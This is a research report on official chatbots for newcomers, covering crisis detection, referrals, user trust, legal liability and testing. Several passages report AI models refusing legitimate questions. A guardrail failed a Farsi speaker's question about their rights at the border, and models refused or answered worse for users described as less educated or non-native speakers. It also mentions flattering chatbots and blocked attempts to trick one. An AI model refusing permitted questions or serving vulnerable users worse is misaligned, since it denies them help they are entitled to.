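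There is little evidence for languages other than English. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) reports what its researchers believe is the first suicide-risk classifier for helpline calls in Levantine Arabic, the dialect group of Syria, Lebanon and their neighbours. Trained operators labelled the risk during the calls, which makes the labels more realistic than those that researchers add to social media posts afterwards. The models recognised risk well above chance, but the results varied substantially with the model and the definition of risk, so a town could not adopt one of these models and assume that it works. Spoken calls also differ from typed messages. For typed scenarios, Ticona and Anastasopoulos found that a model's urgency label can change when only the language changes.

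Real emergencies are probably rare on a service that mostly handles questions about offices and forms, so false alarms are common even with a good detector. Suppose 20 of 10,000 messages are emergencies, and the detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the others. It catches 18 emergencies, misses 2 and raises about 200 false alarms, so only about one flag in twelve is a real emergency.

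Whether 200 false alarms are acceptable depends on what a flag does. If it places two phone numbers above the normal answer, a false alarm delays the user by a few seconds, and the operator can set the detector to be very sensitive. If staff spend two minutes reading each flagged message, the false alarms take about seven hours. If the flag alerts the police, a false alarm could bring officers to the home of someone without residence papers. A missed emergency can lead to a death, so the earlier rule for weighing errors justifies many false alarms when a flag only adds phone numbers, but few when it alerts the police.

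A flag does more damage when it suppresses the answer. In *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, a Farsi-speaking user asks whether they can contest a demand from the Croatian authorities to unlock their phone, and mentions that they may buy a new one. The guardrail based on GPT-5 nano failed the answer as guidance on evading the law. The paper notes that this guardrail sometimes confused the user's question with the model's answer, especially in Farsi. In a live service, a person under pressure from border police would have asked about their rights and received a refusal.

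A service for newcomers should check messages for urgency before rejecting any that contain phone numbers, or put emergency contacts in the rejection message. GOV.UK Chat rejects messages with phone numbers before a language model sees them. That is reasonable for tax questions, but a frightened person may well write "please call me" and add a number.

### Why operators use fixed replies

For emergencies, operators often have people write the replies in advance and let the software only choose among them. Language models now avoid the worst mistakes fairly reliably, but they are much worse at helping. *DistressBench* (2026) tested 25 models on 718 English conversations about suicide and self-harm, written by clinicians and crisis counsellors. The median model scored 94.5% on avoiding harmful content and 98.2% on not moralising, but 70.3% on giving resources the user could act on and 46.0%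 on de-escalating the situation. An operator that tests only for harmful output would miss these weaknesses. The scores came from three AI judges calibrated against clinicians on 75 of the conversations.

Detecting a crisis does not guarantee a good reply. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) studied eight models and found signs that a message about suicidal thoughts can trigger the same mechanism that makes a model refuse harmful requests, so that a user in crisis is turned away. Telling the models how the message had been classified did not reliably make their replies safer, and in some settings it replaced inattentive replies with inaccurate ones. *Between Help and Harm* (2025), which covers several types of crisis, found that inappropriate or harmful replies were most common for self-harm and suicidal thoughts.

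A chatbot's replies to urgent questions can change when its operator switches models. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) measured how often models respond directly to 30 suicide-related questions. The average was 26.7% for Kimi K2, 22.0% for Gemini 3 Flash and 11.3% for Ash, a chatbot made for mental health support. The GPT-5 models responded directly more often than any of these. A direct response is not always wrong, since the questions differ in risk. But an operator that rents its model could get different emergency replies after an update, whereas a fixed text stays the same until someone edits it.

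Fixed text also lets a professional translator check each language version before anyone needs it. It appears immediately, while GOV.UK Chat takes an average of 10.7 seconds to answer. Staff can also make the phone number a link. In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, only three of seven chatbots gave a specific number to call. Two of those gave it two messages after the user had indicated suicidal thoughts, and as plain text that the user would have had to type in. A review, *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, cites a test in which 48% of commercial chatbot apps never directed suicidal users to emergency services. These are mostly older systems, and adding a fixed message with a linked number costs very little.

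A fixed reply helps only if the software uses it in the right situation. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* describes how a tester posing as a child told a mental health chatbot about being raped. The chatbot said it was sorry to hear this but called the child's concern for connection "really kind of beautiful". The reply reads like a stock phrase meant for someone with relationship worries. CAST's *Live chat and chatbot services*, a guide for charities, advises designing a chatbot's decision trees to identify such risks and warns that automated replies can also create risks.

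Even a correct phone number may not be enough. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* cites interviews with adults who had used chatbots during a crisis. None reported calling the crisis line their chatbot suggested, and some found the referral itself distressing. Such interviews cannot show how common these responses are, and the sample may have missed people who did call. Still, a service should do more than give the number. It can explain what will happen on the call, whether an interpreter is available and whether the call is free, and it can keep responding if the person writes again.

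### Referrals that put people in danger

A referral can be accurate and still endanger the person who follows it. A political refugee who contacts their home country's embassy about a lost passport may reveal their whereabouts to the government they fled. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* lists persecution, arrest and deportation as possible consequences. Applying for a new passport can also count as accepting that government's protection again, which is a ground for losing refugee status under the 1951 Refugee Convention.

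The usual checks miss this risk because the source page supports the sentence, the tone is helpful, and the address is right. The researchers therefore recommend that guardrail policies list referrals to authorities as a risk and include examples of safe and unsafe replies. An operator can also attach the warning to the contact, so that every reply giving an embassy's address begins with "If you have applied for asylum or have refugee status, speak to an adviser before you contact the embassy." The warning then reaches users who have not mentioned their status, which many people will be reluctant to type into a government chatbot.

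Police referrals are harder because an undocumented person in immediate danger may still need the police. A reply about violence can give the emergency number alongside a helpline that does not share information with immigration authorities, if the operator has confirmed that one exists. The violent person may also own the phone or be able to reach it, so the service should avoid sending follow-up notifications and should tell the user how to delete the conversation.

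Some referrals become dangerous when local conditions change. The International Rescue Committee gave the example of a Salvadoran woman travelling through Mexico with her son. She asks for shelter and gets a list of nearby providers. The Star's *AI could help scale humanitarian responses* raises the possibility that conditions may change without the chatbot's information being updated. Sending a family to a closed shelter wastes their evening, and sending them to one in an area that a gang has since taken over could put them in serious danger. Such contacts need an expiry date, after which the software stops showing them until someone has called to check.

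Chatbots may also refer people to services in the wrong country because of the language they write in. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) found that models use the language of a question as a clue to the user's country, so a person may look for agencies that do not exist where they live. For example, a Spanish speaker in Munich could get a helpline in Madrid. The study did not measure how often people act on such answers. Frag Integreat has access to the municipality the user has chosen, and a service with that information should select emergency contacts by location and use the language only for the wording.

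### Signpost's criteria and the problem with commands

The International Rescue Committee's Signpost network drew up criteria for its chatbot's replies, mostly from the principles that its human moderators already followed. As Signpost defines them, a good reply is:

- trauma-informed, with supportive language that matches the person's tone and concern
- client-centred, which means simple, specific to the person and focused on their most urgent need
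- safe, with no opinions, stereotypes or political statements, and with a transfer to an expert when the case calls for one
- honest about expectations, so that it does not overstate what the chatbot or the recommended organisation can do

Signpost considered accuracy as a further criterion but decided that these four partly overlapped with it. That leaves a gap, because a reply can be kind, personal and modest and still give an outdated phone number. Some of Signpost's sample sentences are also weak as referrals. One encourages people to "reach out and seek the assistance you need" without naming anyone to contact. The better sample names an organisation and the need it can help with.

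Signpost has separate, stricter rules for the software. Signpost's *A Non-Technical Explainer* describes 166 instructions to the model, including one to explain the limits of its knowledge when the articles do not contain the answer. Another 58 rules apply to the finished draft, one of which requires the chatbot to flag self-harm to humans immediately. At the time, the option to speak to a human was still under construction. The self-harm rule can protect users only if the software delivers the alert and someone is there to read it.

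The fourth criterion exists because Signpost's protection officers objected to the chatbot commanding people to take action in an authoritative tone. Signpost now wants replies such as "Reaching out to X organization would be a good first step". This is sensible because a chatbot rarely knows enough about someone's life to tell them what to do, and a newcomer may read an instruction from an official-looking service as an order.

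But the therapists in *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* had the opposite complaint, that the chatbots were not directive enough with a suicidal user. Both objections can be right, because they concern different situations. When a baby will not wake up, "Call 112 now" is better than a remark about good first steps. In an asylum case, the person decides whether to appeal, and the reply can convey the urgency with a fact, such as "The court has to receive your appeal by Tuesday." The embassy warning should also be blunt, since a polite suggestion may lose its force in translation and waiting a day to speak to an adviser does a refugee very little harm.

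## How users act on answers, and who is responsible for mistakes

A wrong answer does most of its harm when someone believes and acts on it. Newcomers are especially likely to do so because they have little to compare the answer with.

### Why newcomers rarely notice a mistake

People who know a country's system often sense when an answer is incomplete. Some participants in *Transient Non-Use* (2026), a study of people migrating to the United States, lacked that knowledge. They knew that they had to report a change of address to the Department of Homeland Security, but not that immigration enforcement, the courts and a supervision programme each had to be told separately. If a chatbot had told them to notify the department, the answer would have seemed complete to them.

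Newcomers and advisers organise the same information differently. *Understanding How International Students in the U.S. Are Using Conversational AI* (2026) cites research in which migrants grouped their questions by everyday topics, such as banking or transport, while advisers thought in sequences, such as getting a residence permit before opening a bank account. A newcomer who reads a correct answer about opening an account may not realise that they need to complete an earlier step first.

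Checking an answer is even harder when the source is in a language the user can't read. Jenia Yudytska, who helps run online groups for Ukrainians in Austria, gives an example in *Digital mutual aid among migrants, in the shadow of ChatGPT* (Language on the Move, 2026). ChatGPT claimed that Ukrainians had to hand in their old refugee ID cards, and linked to the City of Vienna's website. According to the website, they did not have to. ChatGPT had dropped a negation, and someone who can't read German would not discover this by following the link.

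An official logo can make people less careful. In tests of GOV.UK Chat, users took the crown logo as a sign that the tool was trustworthy. *How we’re designing GOV.UK Chat* lists three mistaken beliefs among users: that errors could come only from badly asked questions, that information from GOV.UK could not be inaccurate, and that they would spot any errors themselves. Some users in an earlier experiment dismissed the risk because they associated GOV.UK with a duty of care, according to the Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024).

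The designers responded by replacing a warning page with a series of timed messages and a choice between "I understand" and "tell me more". Just under 80% of participants then understood that answers could be wrong. It's unclear how much the logo contributes to the problem. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on chatbots that organisations offer to the public, describes the effect of branding as understudied.

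### Warnings, source links and expressed doubt

Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and acting on it. Most studies measure only whether users act on it. General warnings that a chatbot can make mistakes are easy to add, but they had the weakest and most mixed effects in the review.

One trial tested such a warning on government webpages. In *AI chatbots in public services* (2023), the Behavioural Insights Team asked about 5,000 UK adults to use these pages to answer questions about a rent increase and a child's health. Most participants also had one of four versions of a chatbot. Two versions filled the top of the page, and one of these two began by explaining the chatbot's limits. Afterwards, 59% of people in each of these two groups rated AI as trustworthy, so the explanation made no difference to trust.

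A more recent experiment, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), tested labels on a chatbot that flattered its users. Labelling it as AI didn't change people's opinion of it or how much its advice influenced them. More detailed warnings changed their opinion but not the chatbot's influence. The result may not carry over to public information, where the concern is factual errors, such as a wrong deadline, rather than flattery.

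Warnings that make people less likely to rely on bad answers can also put them off good ones. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had 400 people solve logic problems and estimate the number of beans in a jar, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o that was sometimes wrong. The researchers tried a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied the answer. These measures reduced reliance on bad advice, but generally on good advice too. Only the disclaimer helped people tell good advice from bad, and only on the logic problems. Highlighting had the least effect on reliance.

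Source links have better evidence behind them. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 American adults difficult yes/no and either/or questions with prepared AI answers, half of them wrong. The table shows how often participants submitted the same answer as the AI:

| The AI's answer came with | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
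|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Source links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| An explanation and source links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The wrong answers look more persuasive than expected because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong without help. Adding links to an answer without an explanation raised agreement with right answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones. Explanations raised agreement with both. The last row is the most relevant because public chatbots usually explain their answers. In that row, links reduced agreement with wrong answers by only about six percentage points.

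Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link. Even so, adding links to a bare wrong answer raised people's average confidence in their final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. The linked pages in this experiment were mostly accurate, so anyone who read them had a good chance of finding the mistake. But when a chatbot has drawn on an outdated page, the link leads to the same outdated rule. Participants answered trivia questions in their own country, with nothing at stake. A newcomer has more reason to check an official answer but will find checking harder.

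Chatbots can also word their answers more cautiously, but a "probably" that makes an English speaker check the answer may have less effect after translation. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that people's reliance on expressions of certainty differs between languages, and that the risk of over-reliance remains high across them.

Specific warnings look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people catch its errors in three areas. A chatbot for newcomers could write, "Your letter should give the deadline near the end. If it differs from this answer, follow the letter." The user could then check the answer against the letter, although nobody seems to have tested such a warning with newcomers.

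### Unequal answers to the same question

A model may answer less accurately when a user seems less educated or less fluent in English. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, placed short user descriptions before multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. All three models (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B) answered the misconception questions less accurately when the user appeared to have little education or to be a non-native English speaker. Claude refused almost 11% of questions from foreign users with little education, compared with 3.6% when there was no description. In one refusal, it wrote that the question seemed to be outside the user's experience of life in a small village.

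These models are now outdated, and the researchers concede that the invented users were caricatures. Later tests found smaller but persistent differences. In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested three Claude models with users of different reading levels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest of the three, correctly answered 48.5% of a set of hard science questions for basic readers and 53.8% for advanced readers. On easier trivia, the figures were almost identical (92.5% and 92.6%).

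Irrelevant personal details sometimes caused refusals. When a Colombian swimmer asked who invented the hovercraft, a model refused to answer because the question did not fit the swimmer's background. Newcomers often begin with such details, so a live service could see similar refusals. A short instruction to act as an objective question-answering assistant helped a lot. On one test, irrelevant descriptions changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy by 22% without the instruction and 0.3% with it. But the gap between reading levels on the science questions appeared even with the instruction.

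Unequal refusals seem to be a shrinking problem. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found fewer needless refusals in newer model families, except in Gemma. The choice of model affected refusals more than the user's described identity did. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), GPT-4 and a Llama model refused nobody, but their tone and how much they hedged varied with the user.

Even without a description, a user's writing can affect the answer. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) gave 34 open models English requests that varied in fluency. They rated five aspects of each request's writing, such as vocabulary and spelling, on a four-point scale. For the aspects they kept in the analysis, each additional point raised response quality by 0.04 to 0.14 on a five-point scale, compared with about 0.21 for a model ten times larger. The requests were for help with writing,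 so the effect on factual answers may differ.

None of these experiments tested a chatbot that answers only from vetted pages. A model given the right passage has less room to vary the facts, but it could still leave out an exception to keep an answer simple. An operator can test for this by sending the same question with several introductions, some in broken German, and comparing the deadlines and conditions in the replies.

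### What people use instead

People who get no useful answer from an official service can ask other migrants or a general chatbot, and the two sources increasingly overlap. Yudytska co-runs two groups on the messaging app Telegram, with about 3,700 and 8,300 members, where volunteers answer questions on topics from buckwheat to residence permits. The volunteers know the practical problems and share a language with the people asking, but they misremember rules, mistranslate terms and have to deal with rumours.

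In 2025 members began posting ChatGPT's answers in the groups. One answer told a Ukrainian woman that she was legally obliged to have health insurance, which is true in Germany but not in Austria. Another cited a law on industrial chemicals in a discussion about translating documents. According to Yudytska, people defend such answers more stubbornly than they defend ordinary rumours because the answers look official, with neat formatting, German abbreviations and section signs. Correcting them takes so much unpaid work that Yudytska has considered quitting. Other administrators welcome ChatGPT because it saves them time.

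The groups now require members to label AI-generated information. The label helps other members decide what to trust, and the open discussion lets them object. When someone asks ChatGPT or an official chatbot in private, nobody else sees the answer or can challenge it.

People with more alternatives can also prefer AI advice. In *Objection Overruled!* (2024), lay people could tell ChatGPT's legal advice from that of UK lawyers but still favoured ChatGPT's.

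### Is an imperfect official chatbot better than nothing?

The case for an official chatbot is that people will ask a machine anyway, so they should have one that uses the right sources. The Government Digital Service reports that GOV.UK Chat is 90% accurate and scores higher than widely used consumer assistants on questions about government, but it gives no figures for the comparison. Many of the chatbot's inaccurate answers covered only part of the question. The chatbot answers 88% of in-scope questions. If 90% of those answers are accurate, about 79 of every 100 in-scope questions get an accurate answer, 9 get an inaccurate one and 12 get none.

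The Icelandic study *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a public service about the European Union before its relaunch. One searched the service's own expert-written articles, and the other searched the web. Experts objected to at least one source in 35% of the web answers they reviewed, usually because it was untrustworthy or irrelevant. They objected to the service's own articles far less often, and only because these were out of date. However, the web version answered more questions. Listing trusted websites in its prompt raised those sites' share of the citations only from 12% to 21%.

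The case against is that people may trust an official chatbot too much. If $e$ is the share of answers that are wrong and $a$ is the share of users who act on a wrong answer without noticing, the share of users misled is

$$m = e \times a$$

An official chatbot can mislead more people than a less accurate general one if users trust it more. For example, if the official chatbot is wrong 10% of the time and 90% of users act on its mistakes, it misleads 9 users in 100. If the general chatbot is wrong 20% of the time and 40% of users act on its mistakes, it misleads 8 in 100. These figures are invented, and the real difference in trust is probably smaller, since the Telegram groups' experience suggests that many people believe ChatGPT too. If trust is similar, the more accurate service misleads fewer people.

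Accuracy in tests can also exaggerate how much a chatbot helps users. Blanchard and colleagues describe a medical study in which lay people using a strong model identified conditions no better than people using their ordinary resources, although the model did well on its own. In the BIT trial, participants who had a chatbot answered slightly less accurately than those who had only the government page. BIT found no inaccurate information in the conversations and suggests that the chatbot distracted participants from a short, clear page.

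On this evidence, a well-maintained official chatbot is probably better than a general one for questions its pages cover. There is much less reason to think it is better than a clear page for a simple question, or than a counsellor for a complicated case. Whether a chatbot helps users therefore depends on what it replaces. If a town cuts counselling hours to pay for one, some users will be worse off.

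### Disclaimers and the duty to identify AI

GOV.UK Chat warns new users on one of three introductory screens that AI can make mistakes, and encourages them to check the linked pages (Government Digital Service, *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app*, 2026). The government's guidance page *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) adds that AI tools can confidently give false information. After testing the chatbot's tax answers, LITRG reminded readers that taxpayers are still responsible for following the rules, and advised them to take screenshots.

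The EU's AI Act requires a more basic notice. Under Article 50, providers must make sure people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The Act set this duty to start on 2 August 2026. The notice must be clear and reach people by their first interaction, but it need not mention possible errors. On a service like Frag Integreat, where an adviser can take over the conversation, it also makes sense to mark each change between machine and person.

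The best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, Canada. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt booked a full-price flight because the airline's chatbot had said that customers could claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Moffatt kept a screenshot of this answer. The chatbot had also linked to a page on the airline's website, which correctly said that the policy did not allow such claims. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. The tribunal rejected this argument, held the airline responsible for the misleading information and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

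The ruling suggests that an operator can't escape responsibility just by linking to the correct page. However, it does not bind other courts, and it concerns a company and its customer. The decision also did not depend on a prominent warning that the chatbot might be wrong, so it is unclear how much such a warning would have protected the airline.

### Relying on wrong official information

A person who follows wrong official information may want compensation, or may want the authority to act as if the information had been right. In Germany, a public authority can owe compensation if an official negligently gives wrong information and someone suffers a loss by relying on it. The courts developed this rule for human officials, so with a chatbot, a claimant would probably have to show that the authority was negligent in choosing, testing or supervising the software.

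German social security law offers a stronger remedy. If an authority's wrong advice costs someone a benefit, the courts can require the authority to treat the person as if it had advised them correctly, as far as the law allows. Promises are harder to enforce, because a promise to issue a particular decision generally binds an authority only if the competent office makes it in writing. A chat message about a permit renewal would hardly be enough.

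In England, courts can sometimes hold a public body to what it told someone, but only if the statement was clear and unqualified. A chatbot's warning that its answer may be wrong is a qualification, so it could weaken the user's case even if the user ignored it.

Compensation is of little use to someone who has missed an asylum deadline and faces deportation. German administrative courts can excuse a missed deadline if the person was not at fault and applies promptly, normally within two weeks of the obstacle ending. But the decision letter should explain how and when to appeal. If those instructions were missing or wrong, the woman with the rejected application would generally have a year to appeal. Otherwise, the court would probably ask why she followed the chatbot instead of the letter. A chatbot should therefore always direct users to the instructions in their letter.

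### Where information becomes legal advice

German law restricts who may give legal advice, even for free. The Legal Services Act (*Rechtsdienstleistungsgesetz*) defines a legal service as work on another person's specific affairs that requires a legal examination of the individual case. Explaining that some rejections have a one-week appeal deadline is general information, but telling the woman that her rejection is unlawful and that she should appeal would require examining her case.

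Lawyers may provide such services, and public authorities may do so within their own area of responsibility. A town can advise families about its nursery fees, but asylum appeals are generally outside its remit. Welfare organisations may also advise people, provided that legally qualified staff do the work or guide those who do. These rules suit a service that passes difficult cases to a counsellor better than one that tries to resolve them itself.

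The law is less clear about when software gives legal advice. In 2021 Germany's Federal Court of Justice allowed a website that produced contracts from users' answers to a questionnaire, reasoning that the software dealt with typical situations and did not examine any particular user's case. A chatbot that reads a user's rejection letter and assesses the chances of an appeal looks much more like individual advice. Adding "This is not legal advice" to the reply would not decide whether it counts as legal advice, because the definition depends on what the service does.

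A chatbot gives a more accurate and safer answer about deadlines if it first asks what kind of rejection the person received and when the letter arrived. But each such question brings the service closer to examining an individual case. An operator can limit this problem by asking only for facts that the user can copy from the letter, showing the official rule for each possibility, and leaving any judgement about the case to a counsellor.

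## Testing a service before and after launch

An authority that has to defend its chatbot in court will need records of how it tested the software. Testing also matters because users rarely notice mistakes, so an operator that waits for complaints will miss most mistakes.

### What to test

An overall accuracy figure can show that a service has a problem, but not which part needs repair. Each part needs its own test:

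| Part | What to measure | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Search | How often the model receives the right passage | Questions that an expert has matched to a section of a page |
| Detection | The share of unanswerable questions caught, and the share of answerable ones refused | A mix of both kinds, in proportions close to real use |
| Truth | The share of answers that agree with the current rules | Reviewers who compare each answer with the page and the law |
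| Completeness | The share of necessary deadlines, conditions and exceptions that the answer includes | A list that an expert writes before seeing any answers |
| Referral | The share of recommended contacts that can deal with the question | Calls and visits to the offices |
| Languages | All of these, for each language | The same questions, as native speakers would ask them |

An operator can easily turn an answerable question into an unanswerable one by removing the relevant sentences from a test copy of the pages and asking the question again. If the question is about a deadline and the chatbot still gives the date, either another page contains it or the model learned it in training. The operator can tell which by checking the passages that the model received.

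For each question, testers can write down the facts a good answer needs and the claims it must not make. For "How long do I have to appeal my asylum decision?", the list would include both time limits, the cases each applies to, and the urgent application people need in the one-week cases. An answer promising that an appeal always suspends deportation would fail. If the list also names the page and legal provision behind each fact, staff can find every affected question when a rule changes.

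If a test finds ten mistakes in 200 answers, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 9%. An operator that wants separate figures for six languages therefore needs to test at least 200 answers in each.

### Where the questions come from

Real questions are the best guide to what people will type. Canada's federal government has collected many in public trials of AI Answers, a chatbot that answers from federal websites. In the first trial, 42% of the questions were about immigration services, such as work permits and visas, and in the second, 38% were (Government of Canada, 2025).

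The trials exposed problems that a set of neatly written test questions would have missed. The Canadian Digital Service's *AI Answers* (2025) reports that 12% of questions in June 2025 were only one or two words long. The team began to block very short questions and offer a search instead. It also cut the maximum length from 400 to 260 characters, because longer questions were often confusing or were attempts to manipulate the system. In the third trial, answers to follow-up questions were 2% more likely to contain errors. Some users in the second trial apparently never saw the chatbot's clarifying questions because they did not scroll down.

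Blocking questions changes what later accuracy figures mean, because the blocked questions probably appear in them neither as errors nor as refusals. The figures would then leave out newcomers who know only one word for what they need, or who need more than 260 characters to describe a family's situation.

An operator has no log of users' questions before launch, but it can ask counsellors to write down the questions they hear in a week, word for word and without names. This would probably yield more than an online form like the one Kleinle gave up on. Even a log from a live service covers only people who found the chatbot and could use it.

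Experts can add rare but serious questions, such as one about the appeal deadline for someone in detention. They know where the rules have exceptions, though they tend to use the official terms. A language model can generate thousands of questions and cover every page. But it writes most of them from text that contains the answer, so the set will barely test how the chatbot handles unanswerable questions unless the operator adds some.

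Language models can also score the answers. The main weakness of these automatic judges is that they often overlook omissions. An operator can check a judge by having people score a few hundred of the same answers, including some in each language. Of the 1,155 questions scored in Canada's third trial, software scored 174, all with "similar answers to similar questions". Restricting a judge to familiar cases is a sensible precaution, but new kinds of mistake are most likely in unfamiliar ones.

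### CitizenQuery-UK: a large generated test

*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) presents 22,066 generated questions and answers about British government services. The researchers collected 2,781 pages from GOV.UK and had the language model Qwen 2.5 72B write nine pairs for each page. Each question comes from an invented person with a given age, education, income and region. The researchers modelled the wording on posts in online forums, mainly Reddit, to make it more natural. Three people checked a sample of 100 pairs twice.

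The scoring has three steps:

1. A small classifier decides whether the model has abstained. If it has, the answer gets no score.
2. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, splits the answer into separate claims. It has already split the reference answer in the same way.
3. The same Llama model decides, for each claim, whether the reference answer supports it.

If the reference contains $K$ facts and the tested answer makes $\hat{K}$ claims, of which $S$ have support, then

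$$\text{precision} = \frac{S}{\hat{K}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right)$$

and the score is the F1 of the two. Take a reference with 4 facts and an answer with 8 claims, 6 of them supported. Precision is 75%, recall is 100% and the score is 0.86.

This recall can miss the omissions that matter most to newcomers, because it counts supported claims rather than the reference facts they cover. Suppose there are four reference facts: the appeal goes to a court, the limit is two weeks after a simple rejection, it is one week in other cases, and those cases also need an urgent application. An answer could get a perfect score without mentioning the one-week limit if it made four supported claims: the person can appeal, the appeal goes to a court, there is a time limit, and the limit is two weeks after a simple rejection.

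Majithia and colleagues tested 11 models on 7,355 of the pairs, or on 500 for the four ChatGPT models. These are some of the results when the prompt contained no examples:

| Model | Abstained | Mean score | Median score | Standard deviation | Extra claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.38% | 0.873 | 0.923 | 0.183 | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.16% | 0.847 | 0.923 | 0.217 | 6.7 |
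| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.80% | 0.815 | 0.897 | 0.226 | 5.4 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.20% | 0.810 | 0.956 | 0.329 | 14.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.37% | 0.745 | 0.857 | 0.269 | 5.7 |

Newer models have since replaced several of these, but the spread of the scores is still useful. ChatGPT 5.2's typical answer scored higher than Claude 4.5 Haiku's, but its average was lower because more of its answers scored very badly. An operator should read the worst answers before choosing a model, because looking only at the typical answer would lead it to pick the one that fails more people.

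Abstention ranged from 0% to 1.58% across all models and prompts. The classifier wrongly labelled about one valid answer in 150 as an abstention, so most of these rates are too low to distinguish from zero. Low abstention is not a fault in itself, because GOV.UK answers every question in the set and a model that knows the answer is right to give it. Majithia and colleagues nevertheless treat it as a sign that models are too eager to answer. The low scores do show that the models sometimes gave a poor answer when they could have abstained.

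The models answered from memory, without source documents, so the results show what someone might get from a general chatbot without web search. They are weak evidence about a service like GOV.UK Chat. A service that finds the right passage should answer almost all of these questions, so an operator would have to add unanswerable ones to test whether it abstains when it should.

Every answer model made more claims than the reference, by 5 to 17 on average, and a user has to find the one relevant deadline among them. Showing the models three examples made six of them less wordy, but five of those six then scored lower. Shortening answers can apparently remove facts along with the padding, so an operator should check completeness again afterwards.

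The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, is another weak point because it was also one of the tested models and may have favoured its own answers. It may also have been lenient, since the reference answers average about 500 characters and seem too short to support most of the claims in Claude's much longer answers. However, the researchers found only minor differences between the judge's verdicts and those of people. The reference answers also go out of date whenever GOV.UK changes.

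The researchers have published software that builds a similar set from any government website, so a town could make one from its own pages.

### GOV.UK Chat's two pilots

The Government Digital Service tested GOV.UK Chat with the public before the 2026 launch. In the first pilot, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions in a web version. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions over four weeks in a test version of the GOV.UK app. Accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest measurement to 90%, and the chatbot now answers 88% of in-scope questions.

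Subject experts and automatic tools scored the answers, counting an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards for published GOV.UK content. The remaining 10% therefore includes both incomplete and false answers, and the Service does not publish the share of each. It also gives a single figure for all topics, so accuracy on visa questions may be lower than that figure.

Accuracy has to be read together with the answer rate, because refusing difficult questions raises accuracy and lowers the answer rate. The Service has not published the answer rate for the early accuracy figure of 76%. If the chatbot answered every in-scope question then, 76 in 100 got an accurate answer, compared with about 79 now, and inaccurate answers fell from 24 to 9 per 100. If it refused some questions, the gain in accurate answers was larger and the fall in inaccurate ones smaller. The second case is more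 likely, because the web version left some users without an answer.

In the app pilot, the team reviewed the answers to 1,338 in-scope questions. If both rates come from this review, chance alone should not move either by more than about two percentage points. The user satisfaction figures are much less certain because the team analysed only 45 responses to its follow-up survey. Of the respondents, 73% found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied, which matches 33 and 29 of the 45 responses.

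The pilots also tested security. Users tried 508 times to trick the chatbot into an inappropriate or harmful reply, and the guardrails stopped every attempt.

### What "accurate" left out in Canada's trials

In the Canadian trials, an answer could be accurate without being "golden", which meant fully correct and useful. In the first trial, 94% of the scored answers were accurate but only 66% were golden. In the second, 95% were accurate and 80.5% were golden. The share of scored answers that were accurate but had some other weakness fell from 28% to 14.5%, so an operator that tracked only accuracy would have missed most of the improvement.

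Accuracy rose to 96.7% in the third trial, but the questions had changed. The government had invited users mainly from pages about employment insurance, public service jobs and pensions, Indian Status, flu and measles. These subjects may have been easier, which could explain part of the rise.

The size of the first sample is also unclear. The Canadian Digital Service reports that experts scored 800 questions, but the Government of Canada reports that they scored 13% of 1,763, or about 230. The government's total for all three trials, 30% of 7,851 questions, is consistent only with the smaller number.

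In the first trial, 8.4% of questions were in 19 languages other than English and French, and the answers to these were less accurate. The team then improved the translation of questions into English. In the second trial, the team scored 94 answers in 22 such languages, and the scores were similar to those for English and French. The average is encouraging, but about four answers per language are too few to show that the chatbot works in any particular one.

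### Small trials in Munich and for Turkey

The City of Munich reports on its *Integreat* project page that the Integreat chatbot, tested while still in beta, gave accurate answers in about half of the cases, including more complex ones. When the content did not cover a question, the chatbot reliably indicated that no answer was available. The city does not report how many questions were asked or how the other half divided between wrong answers and refusals. If nearly all were refusals, the towns mostly needed more content or a better search, but a large share of wrong answers would have been a reason not to launch.

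In May 2025, twelve people tried the chatbot in the waiting area of a counselling centre for language and careers. On average, they rated the translations 4.9 out of 5, the linked pages 4.8 and the answers 4. A waiting room is a good place to find people who can judge whether the text is readable and helpful, but people who come for advice can hardly judge whether an answer is correct. There were also too few ratings to compare the chatbot's 24 languages.

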